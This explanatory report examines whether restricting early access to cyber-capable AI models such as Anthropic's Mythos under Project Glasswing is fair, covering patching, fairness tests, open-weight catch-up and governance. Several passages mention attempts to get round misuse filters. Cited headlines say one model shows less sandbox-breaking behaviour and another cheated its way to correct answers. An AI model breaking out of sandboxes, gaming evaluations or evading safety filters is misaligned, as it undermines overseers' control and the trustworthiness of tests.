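# The Fairness of Restricting Early Access to Powerful AI Models

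## What restricted early access is and how its fairness can be judged

Restricted early access is the practice of letting selected organisations use a new AI model, or a less restricted version of one, before others may use it. AI developers have long shown unreleased models to a few customers to get feedback. Since April 2026, the models that are best at finding and attacking weak points in software have gone first to chosen companies and governments, to let them repair their systems before criminals and hostile states get anything comparable. Organisations and states are insiders if they have early access and outsiders if they don't. The gatekeeper is the developer, government or public body that decides who gets access.

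Those without early access often run the same software and face the same attackers as those with it, but they have to wait for the tool that would help. Whether this is unfair to them depends partly on what the tool does, which is a technical matter, and partly on which idea of fairness one applies.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Nearly all large programs contain mistakes, some of which weaken security. These are called vulnerabilities. An exploit is a method of using a vulnerability, for instance to steal data or take control of a machine, and a patch is a correction that removes the vulnerability.

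A flaw in OpenBSD, a free operating system with a reputation for tight security, illustrates the three terms. Computers that exchange data over the internet confirm to each other which pieces have arrived. The vulnerability was that OpenBSD's code for reading these confirmations failed to check for one kind of impossible answer. The exploit was a few malformed messages, which an attacker could use to crash any machine running the system by connecting to it and sending them. Claude Mythos Preview, a model built by the US developer Anthropic, found the vulnerability, which had been there for 27 years according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, by the programmer Willison (2026), identifies the patch in OpenBSD's public records, dated 25 March 2026. The patch is a short extra check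 that makes the system skip a confirmation whose range starts too early.

A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. It also reveals the flaw, since anyone can compare the old and new code to find it. This leaves little time to install the patch. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes in one of Anthropic's tests to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of that operating system.

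A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find or exploit vulnerabilities at or above expert level. It searches a program's code for assumptions that an attacker could violate, then runs the program to test whether each possible flaw is real. If one isn't, it looks elsewhere. It can also combine several flaws, each of little use alone, into one attack. Mythos Preview combined several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, which most of the world's servers run on, to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

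The change from one model to the next was abrupt. Willison quotes an experiment in which Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried several hundred times to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits and succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model produced 181 working exploits. (Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched the flaws.)

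Defenders and attackers need mostly the same help from such a model. Both need to find flaws, and both often need working exploits. Defenders need them because an exploit is the surest proof that a suspected flaw is real and worth repairing quickly, and because many organisations pay specialists to break into their own systems, a service known as penetration testing. The two sides differ only afterwards, when one writes a patch and the other breaks in. A control that checks only the request therefore can't easily tell them apart. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that in both security and biology, a query that is useful from a professional may be dangerous from someone else.

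The gatekeeper therefore has to consider who is asking. This approach is generally called differential access, which means shaping who can use a model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. It creates the fairness problem because a rule about who may make certain requests, unlike a ban on those requests for everyone, has to separate the people and organisations the gatekeeper trusts from those it does not trust, or does not trust yet.

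### From GPT-2 to Mythos 5.2

Developers had held back models on safety grounds before. In February 2019 the US developer OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent text, but published only the smallest of its four versions because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, all as open-weight models, meaning files that anyone can download and run and that the developer cannot take back. A few research groups received the larger versions early to study misuse. Almost everyone else got access at the same time, and getting it earlier did not make anyone's computers safer.

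Project Glasswing differed in this respect. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, together with Mythos Preview, a model it said it did not plan to make generally available. News of the model had leaked in March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, recalls a draft announcement, published by accident, that warned of a coming wave of models able to exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond. Glasswing was meant to give defenders what Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls "a head start", or time to use the capability before attackers have a comparable one.

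The announcement lists twelve organisations, Anthropic itself and eleven partners. Seven of the partners are large technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom. The others are two security firms, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them in the announcement. Anthropic's later figure of roughly 50 initial partners covers both groups.

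By 2 June, those partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. That day, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations based in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) names power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware as industries that were poorly represented in the first round. The policy's time scale comes from Anthropic's forecast, in the same text, that within 6 to 12 months many other AI companies would have models of this class and might release them with nothing to prevent misuse.

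A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic changed the form of the restriction by releasing one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with misuse filters, which block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 went to the existing Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity filters removed. Fable's filters are separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When a filter is triggered, an older, weaker model answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable performed practically as well as Mythos.

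In April, outsiders could not use the model. From June, they could use it for nearly everything except the security work that had prompted the restriction, although a US government order led Anthropic to suspend both versions temporarily that month. A company that wanted to test its own defences might still get answers from the older model instead. Anthropic conceded that the filters also caught harmless requests, and said it had set them strictly so that it could release the model sooner.

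Later steps blurred the line further. In August, Anthropic began letting business customers on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 to scan their own code, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they cannot direct the model, so they cannot tell it to write an attack. On 6 October the company opened a wider scheme, to which security teams apply, with three tiers of access, and moved the Glasswing members into the highest. On 9 November it released version 5.2 of both models, which again share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The public version had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than in version 5.1, according to an Anthropic figure reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2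 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Some coverage overstates the remaining barrier. Under the published rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), independent researchers and volunteer maintainers may apply for the lowest tier, which includes Mythos 5.2 with more filters than higher tiers. Contrary to these rules, news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei* states that private persons cannot get Mythos 5.2.

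OpenAI restricts access too. It vets security researchers and organisations before it lets them use a version of its GPT-5.5 model with fewer misuse filters, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports. The two companies now help to decide which defenders work with the best tools, which is the worry expressed in the article's title.

### Four tests of fairness

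People may call restricted early access unfair for different reasons. Some may object to who got the model, others to how the recipients were chosen, and others to a private company making that choice at all. Someone who accepts all of that may still ask what the people who must wait will get in return. Each complaint needs its own test, and evidence that resolves one may be irrelevant to the others.

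**Distributive fairness.** An arrangement is distributively fair if the way it divides benefits and risks can be justified to each person affected. The shares need not be equal. People without early access may be better off under a restriction than under immediate release to everyone, provided that those with access use the time to repair software that both groups use. Glasswing rests on this argument. Anthropic estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Nearly all of those people will never use the model but will benefit from the repairs.

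The argument is strongest for shared software such as browsers and operating systems, where one patch serves everybody. It is weaker for systems that each organisation builds or configures for itself, since a patch to Linux does not fix a flaw in a hospital's own booking program. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks was considering this wider range of systems when he said, in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), that a capability confined to 200 organisations makes almost no difference. Anthropic's own estimate supports his point, since it wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and 200 partners would be at most about one in a thousand of them.

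Early access can also give partners a commercial advantage. The first 50 or so partners were mostly US companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026), and some of them sell security products. When news of Mythos leaked in March, shares in several security firms, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, fell by between 5% and 11% because investors thought that such models might replace the firms' products. Within weeks, both companies were launch partners, while rivals without access faced the same threat with no early look at it. Public safety can justify early access for the repairs that these partners made, but it does not obviously justify an advantage over competitors, so an account of distributive fairness has to treat the two separately.

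A decision is **procedurally fair** if the body making it follows known rules, gives reasons, hears those affected and offers them a way to appeal. The first months of Glasswing look poor by this standard. Anthropic gave a general reason for its choices, the harm that an attack on a partner's code could do, and it pointed maintainers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse) to an application form. Most others had no form, and Axios describes organisations lobbying the company behind the scenes for two months. Outsiders also could not check whether the choices matched the stated reason, because Anthropic did not publish a list of the 150 organisations that joined in June. SecurityWeek could name some of them, including the telecoms company BT and the manufacturer Hitachi, only because those organisations had announced it themselves.

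The October rules are a real improvement. They state who may apply for each tier and what evidence to provide, and they set targets of two days for decisions on the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one. A refused applicant may reapply after seven days, but this is weaker than an appeal, which would put the case before someone other than the person who refused it. Anthropic also reserves the right to withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A company needs some power of this kind because it may have to cut off an attacker within minutes. The fairness of the procedure also depends on what happens the next day if the user turns out to have been a penetration tester doing an authorised job.

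**Legitimacy.** Even a gatekeeper that chooses well and by good rules can be asked what entitles it to choose. Legitimacy is the right of a body to make decisions that others have reason to accept. The best-known account of it for bodies that operate across borders is *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, which discusses institutions such as the World Trade Organization. The paper distinguishes two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. Ruling, in their account, includes making rules and attaching benefits to compliance, which is a fair description of what a company does when it grants a powerful tool to those who meet its conditions.

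Willison's reaction illustrates the difference between the two senses of legitimacy. He had no access and suspected that "too dangerous to release" was also good publicity, but he concluded that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. If most outsiders felt as he did, Glasswing would have sociological legitimacy, but whether it had normative legitimacy would still be an open question.

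Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard for legitimacy in the normative sense that demands more than state consent but less than full democratic control. They think state consent is too weak, since many governments do not represent their people, and that the democratic control citizens expect at home is too much to demand of international bodies. Under their standard, an institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states and respect the least disputed human rights. It should bring benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and its conduct should not depart grossly from its stated aims and procedures. It should also release enough reliable information for outsiders to judge all this, and let them contest its goals and how it is held accountable for them. *The politics of legitimacy*, a critical paper from 2010, places their proposal in a wider search for standards,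 prompted by the growing gap between the power of international institutions and the justification of their right to govern.

The standard fits a private company only loosely, because no group of states created Anthropic or can dissolve it. It still helps show where the claim is strong and where it is weak. Few would accuse Glasswing of violating basic rights, and its benefits are considerable, though Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run the work. The claim is weaker on consent, because the company names the United States government as its partner in these decisions, while the software in question runs all over the world.

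The weakest point may be the information available to outsiders. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other company yet had misuse filters strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and described the filters as robust enough. Both statements may have been honest, since tests can finish in a week, and the company reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general method of getting round the filters. It also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards such a method in a short trial. But an outsider who had planned around the first statement could not have foreseen the second and had little means of checking either.

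**Reciprocity** is the principle that anyone who accepts a restriction for the common good has a claim to something in return. It fits outsiders awkwardly because they never accepted a restriction, since Anthropic owns the model and did not offer it to them. But the policy relies on their patience, and they carry a risk while they wait. So far they have received benefits including patches for software they share with the insiders, a filtered version of the model after nine weeks, and a promise that Anthropic would publish what it learned. Partners agreed to share lessons with one another "to the extent they're able", which leaves each partner considerable discretion.

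The money went mainly from Anthropic to the participants. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for them to use Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August it added a fund of $35 million in credits. These sums are generous, but Anthropic did not owe them. This matters for reciprocity because people can claim what they are owed but have no claim to a gift, and a company can stop giving in a bad year.

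The OpenBSD repair shows how an arrangement can pass one of these tests and fail another. Every user of the system got the patch free and at the same time, so the distribution is hard to fault. The procedure was less fair. Anthropic's researchers sensibly began with operating systems because so much of the internet depends on them, but they made that choice alone. The maintainers of a program for hospital records had no rule to cite and no one to appeal to if they thought their code should come first. Conversely, a gatekeeper could publish its criteria, explain every refusal and set up an independent appeal, yet admit only firms with fifty or more security staff. Its procedure would be exemplary, but small hospitals would be left exposed.

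## The head start for defenders: how it works and what it has achieved

Whether a small hospital has reason to accept being excluded depends largely on what those with early access do with the extra time. Defenders have to find flaws, verify them, write patches and get the patches installed before attackers catch up, and a delay at any step uses up part of the head start.

### From finding a flaw to installing the patch

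A defender who gets the model starts by choosing which programs to examine, connecting the model to their code and arranging for staff to handle the results. The model then returns a list of possible flaws. Someone has to reproduce each one to see whether it is real and how much damage it could do. If the defender owns the program, its engineers can start writing a patch immediately. If someone else maintains it, as is usual with open-source software, the defender reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, who checks it again, writes and tests a patch, and releases it. Users still have to install the patch.

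These steps are slow compared with a head start of a few months. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, which is half of a six-month head start. If a patch appears sooner, the details stay private until about 45 days after its release. Anthropic follows this convention, which gives users time to update. Users usually install a patch weeks to months after its release, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* (2026).

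That lag has become more dangerous, because a patch reveals the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test, published in October 2026, of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai). The model used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Some patches also fail. *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Oren Yomtov of Terra Security found that the share of open-source fixes later reported as broken rose about eightfold in 2026. In one of his examples, the developers of Roundcube, a webmail program, blocked links to private network addresses in March but overlooked other ways of writing the same addresses. They finished closing the gaps in August.

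The idea of favouring defenders predates Glasswing. AI developers tended to decide on access by asking what harm a capability could do, and seldom asked which defenders could use it safely. But withholding a capability from everyone does not keep it from attackers for long, because they can use an open-weight model that is slightly behind, steal a better model or, in the case of some states, build their own. If developers have denied defenders the capability in the meantime, attackers will use it against systems that nobody has tested with it. Differential access is meant to reduce both this risk and the risk of misuse. The more dangerous a capability is, the fewer recipients get it.

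This reasoning supports early access for insiders, but it also counts against every month that outsiders wait. Anyone who uses it to defend Glasswing has to accept that excluding a competent hospital security team reduces safety, and has to show that admitting the team would reduce it more.

### A worked example

The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders work and how much software the two groups share. An example with invented numbers makes it possible to compare the groups. Suppose attackers get a comparable model six months after the insiders do, and every organisation needs one month after getting access to set up. Each organisation then repairs its remaining flaws at a constant proportional rate, so that the share still open after *w* months of work is e^(−*w*/3), or about 37% after three months and 14% after six.

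| Group | Months of own repair work by month 6 | Flaws still open at month 6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Insiders with access from month 0 | 5 | 19% |
| Outsiders admitted at month 4, sharing no software with insiders | 1 | 72% |
| Outsiders never admitted, with 60% of their flaws in shared software | 0 | 51% |
| Outsiders admitted at month 4, with 60% of their flaws in shared software | 1 | 40% |

The 51% includes all the flaws in the outsiders' own software, which make up 40% of the total. The other 60% are in shared software, and insiders have left 19% of those unpatched, which adds 11 percentage points. These outsiders have 2.7 times as many open flaws as the insiders, but fewer than organisations that get access at month 4 and share no software with insiders. The two groups of outsiders would have the same proportion of flaws open if shared software accounted for about 35% of the first group's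 flaws. For many organisations, what insiders choose to repair may therefore matter more than when the organisations themselves get access.

The distributive fairness of restriction also depends on how it compares with immediate release to everyone, which would give attackers the model at month 0, with every flaw still open. One way to compare the policies is to add up the share of flaws open in each month after attackers get the model, counting all flaws open for one month as 1. Under immediate release the total is 4 for everybody, with 1 from the month of setting up and 3 from the long tail of repairs. Under restriction it is about 0.6 for insiders. For outsiders who get the model only when attackers do, it is 1.9 if they share 60% of their flaws with insiders, and 4 if they share none. By this measure, restriction neither helps nor harms outsiders with entirely separate software, but in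 practice it could harm them if attackers who find the insiders' systems repaired turn to theirs instead.

The result depends mostly on how quickly flaws are repaired. With a time constant of 12 months instead of 3, insiders still have 66% of their flaws open at month 6, outsiders who never get access but share software with them have 80% open, and the restriction does little for anyone. With the 3-month constant, outsiders who install the shared patches two months later than insiders have 62% of their flaws open at month 6 instead of 51%, the same as if attackers had arrived two months early. An outside organisation with only 20% of its flaws in shared software still has 84% open.

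The example also treats all flaws as equally harmful, but an attacker may need only one, so closing 81% of an organisation's flaws does not necessarily cut its risk by 81%.

### What defenders found and repaired

Anthropic reported in May that the first partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in about six weeks. Most partners found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery network, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

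These examples show that some insiders used the head start as intended. However, Anthropic did not report in its update how many of the ten thousand flaws the partners had patched, and outsiders can't work it out. The results are hardest to check for the organisations that had the most privileged access. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that no public count includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products.

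More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. By late May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but that only 1,094 were serious. About 9% were therefore false alarms, and another 28% were real but less serious than the model had estimated. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

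One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, so a fake bank site would have looked real. The maintainers have patched the flaw, and most of the people this protects never had to know about it. A single repair like this can protect more people than hundreds of patches to obscure programs.

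The totals for flaws of all severities show how the work developed between May and November. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, gives the number of reports and patches in May (Coopersmith, 2026). The dashboard itself gives the November figures (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
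| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

Critics have made the results look worse than this. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, and the number spread through reports such as Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Cornelißen found that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, also took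 some 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so these duplicates inflate the number of discoveries but are not evidence of delay.

Other parts of the criticism are harder to answer. Anthropic's 94.2% success rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers can judge the findings much more harshly. VulnCheck reports that curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a vast number of devices, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. Its developers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

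VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. According to Just Security, attackers have historically exploited only 5% to 6% of discovered flaws, so a low figure is normal, and many of these flaws were very recent. The figure is equally consistent with the critics' account and Anthropic's, because the flaws may have been of little use to attackers or defenders may have patched them in time.

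### Why patching became the bottleneck

More computing power lets a model search more code, but people still have to check the results, explain them to maintainers and decide how to change a program without breaking it. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had been sent to maintainers after such a review. Some of the rest were duplicates, though Anthropic says many real flaws were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. Anthropic had also sent maintainers 3,225 reports directly, without the independent check, in some cases because maintainers asked for them. This speeds up reporting but leaves maintainers to sort out the false alarms.

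Many maintainers are volunteers who were already short of time before Mythos. In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Maintainers were also hearing from many other people looking for flaws, which can slow repairs. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, the team behind OpenSSL, another widely used encryption library, said its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that different researchers were using the same AI tools to report the same vulnerabilities.

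Companies that repair their own code are much faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was generally available, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The flaws may have been easier to fix, and Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies not having to go through an outside maintainer. Still, the comparison suggests that having engineers with time to write patches can matter more than having access to the most powerful model.

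It also weakens the part of the worked example that outsiders most depend on. If maintainers had had the open-source reports for two months on average, a patched share of 12% would correspond to a time constant of about 15 months. If that replaced the three months in the example, insiders would still have 72% of their flaws open at month 6, the same share as late entrants had in the original version. The estimate is rough and probably too pessimistic, since some reports are false alarms and Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them. But outsiders without access benefit partly from repairs to open-source software, where the work is slowest.

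Money and coordination may help more than finding more vulnerabilities. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to create a clearinghouse that receives vulnerability reports and speeds up patching. According to Infosecurity Magazine, companies and foundations announced at least five projects with similar aims between May and July. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them.

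### How soon others caught up

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close to Mythos Preview in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May. Both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in a limited set. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Only Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system.

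Defenders can keep their head start after another company releases an equally capable closed model, because that company can vet users and block requests, as OpenAI does. The head start ends when someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, because users can remove whatever restrictions the developer trained into it.

GLM-5.3 came close to that in August, about four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview and well before the earliest date in Anthropic's forecast. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports a test of exploit writing against the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, states that models comparable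 to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in warning about it, but it was also conceding that its own lead had been short. Its forecast was about many companies, though, so one early arrival doesn't show whether the forecast was right.

Broader tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, compared models on an index of cyber ability. GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months before its August release, at the beginning of 2026 and before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular tested the model on 13 attack scenarios with many dependent steps. It completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model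 GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). It seems that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up at writing certain exploits but not at the full range of cyber tasks. Attackers can do damage without the full range, so the head start ended earlier for some kinds of attack than for others.

Government testers had found a similar gap for the previous model, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI described the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but warned that it could not tell whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos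 Preview's sudden jump.

If attackers caught up at month 4, insiders in the worked example would still have 37% of their flaws open. The roughly 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June, two months after the start, would have had only one month to work after setting up. They would still have 72% of their flaws open, minus those that earlier partners had fixed for them. Most of the benefit would have gone to the first 50 or so members and to users of their software.

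Zhipu also gave some defenders early access. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it spent two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted security partners before publishing the weights. That is shorter than the month allowed for setup in the worked example.

Some observers doubted the value of the restriction even earlier. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that freely available models had closed the gap. That went too far, since a well-staffed company can repair a good deal with a four-month lead. But once attackers have an equally capable model, the reason for restricting the original no longer holds, though there is still a case for restricting its successor. As long as the best closed models keep improving, each new one gives organisations with early access another head start, and those that always get access late will be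 behind each time.

In October 2026, there was a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which some called "Black October". Those affected included GitLab, a platform where companies store and build software. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. Disclosures report flaws rather than attacks, and a surge would be expected both if defenders were finding many old flaws and if attackers were about to find the same ones.

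### Leaks and the case for wider access

The head start lasts only until attackers gain access to the model, and Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos. If capable attackers get in during the first month, the insiders in the worked example will not have repaired anything yet. Such a leak still does less harm than an open release, because the developer controls the computers the model runs on and can cut the intruders off, and because a small group can't attack everyone at once.

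The risk of leaks gives a gatekeeper a reason to admit few organisations. Suppose each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of letting an intruder in. Over six months, the chance of at least one intrusion is about 26% with 50 members and 70% with 200. These odds are invented, and better security at each member would lower them. They also assume that a hospital is as likely to leak as a large technology company, which a gatekeeper would have to check. The natural way to reduce this risk is a security requirement that any organisation may try to meet, such as the one Anthropic set for the partners it added in June.

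Matthew Ferren, who formerly worked on military cyber strategy at the US Department of Defense, rejects the premise that the main priority should be to deny attackers access. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* (2026), he argues that AI can shift the balance towards defence only if as many defenders as possible have it, "even if malicious actors also gain access along the way". He compares this with open-source software and bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. Both expose weaknesses that attackers might use, yet make everyone more resilient. He also expects adversaries to develop similar capabilities anyway, citing estimates that China's leading models were three to eight months behind.

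Ferren's argument is strongest for software that only its owner can repair, such as a hospital's own booking program. The hospital needs either the model or someone to use it on the hospital's behalf. His argument is weaker for widely shared open-source code, because thousands of new users would send their findings to the same few maintainers.

Suppose, in the worked example, that everyone gets access at month 0 and attackers therefore obtain the model sooner. Outsiders would reach the 51% that they have under restriction at month 3, after two months of work. Wide access would leave them better prepared if attackers arrived after month 3, and worse prepared if attackers arrived before then. Insiders lose whenever wider access brings attackers forward, because they would have had the model from the start either way. The two groups therefore have different interests in how widely the gatekeeper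 opens access, and the gatekeeper hears mostly from insiders.

Ferren calls programmes like Glasswing a strong start, supports targeted measures against China, and does not want to abolish controlled access. But he worries that AI companies preparing to sell shares to the public may find it hard to keep subsidising other people's security. He wants the US government to pay for the work these companies won't fund, including tests of open-source projects and industrial control systems.

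Anthropic has since moved closer to his position. Its August scheme for scanning business customers' code lets more defenders benefit from Mythos 5, but is much less useful to attackers because customers cannot direct the model. The scheme does little for schools, hospitals and utilities that depend on old systems for which no patches exist. They need money to replace those systems, whether or not they have access to the model.

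## Who has the right to decide: developers, governments or a public body

Until June 2026, the companies that build cyber-capable models alone decided which utilities, banks and software firms would get them first. The US government has since taken a growing part in these decisions, sometimes by order and sometimes by request. Some critics would give the final say to a public body with powers set out in law, rather than to the companies or the government.

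### Developers

A developer's authority starts with ownership. The developer paid for the model and runs it on computers it controls, and companies may generally choose their customers. When Anthropic picked the first Glasswing partners in April, no US agency was responsible for choosing them.

A developer's ownership of a model is a better argument for withholding it than for deciding who gets protection. If a bakery refuses to serve someone, that person is no worse off than if the bakery had never opened. But a bank that cannot get Mythos faces a danger that AI developers are helping to create, because each advance in these models brings attackers closer to having one too.

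Developers' technical knowledge is a stronger argument for letting them decide. A developer's staff work with a model for months before anyone else sees it, so they learn what it can do and where its misuse filters fail before any outsider could. Before OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, for example, it used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack its own filters. It also found that the strongest version, Sol, could find the beginnings of an exploit in the Firefox and Chrome browsers but could not complete one (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

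But developers know much less about who needs the model. Anthropic's first choice of recipients, for example, left power, water and healthcare poorly covered. Choosing well requires knowing, for instance, which water company is a region's only supplier, or which payment system all of a country's banks use. Regulators and ministries are more likely to know this.

Developers also have commercial reasons to choose one recipient over another, since early access can please a large customer or attract a new one. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and had to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. Showing growth favours a quick release and showing safety favours a slow one, but neither aim gives developers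 a reason to choose a small hospital over a large bank.

If the company chooses badly, the people it leaves out have little recourse. They are not its shareholders and usually have no contract with it. They can complain, but complaining works best for those who are already powerful. For example, the Bank of England pressed Anthropic for access on behalf of British banks and soon announced that they would get it.

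Ten days after Glasswing began, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for helping to develop modern AI, objected to the whole arrangement. He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, that it made no sense that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". His objection is about legitimacy, so it would stand even if Anthropic had chosen perfectly. He proposed an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, and wanted governments to require developers not to endanger other countries' infrastructure.

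One reply is that Bengio's agency did not exist in April, so Anthropic could only restrict the model, release it to everyone or give it to nobody. Restricting it was arguably the best of these options. This is a good defence of what the company did in an emergency, but it gets weaker as governments and companies have more time to build something better.

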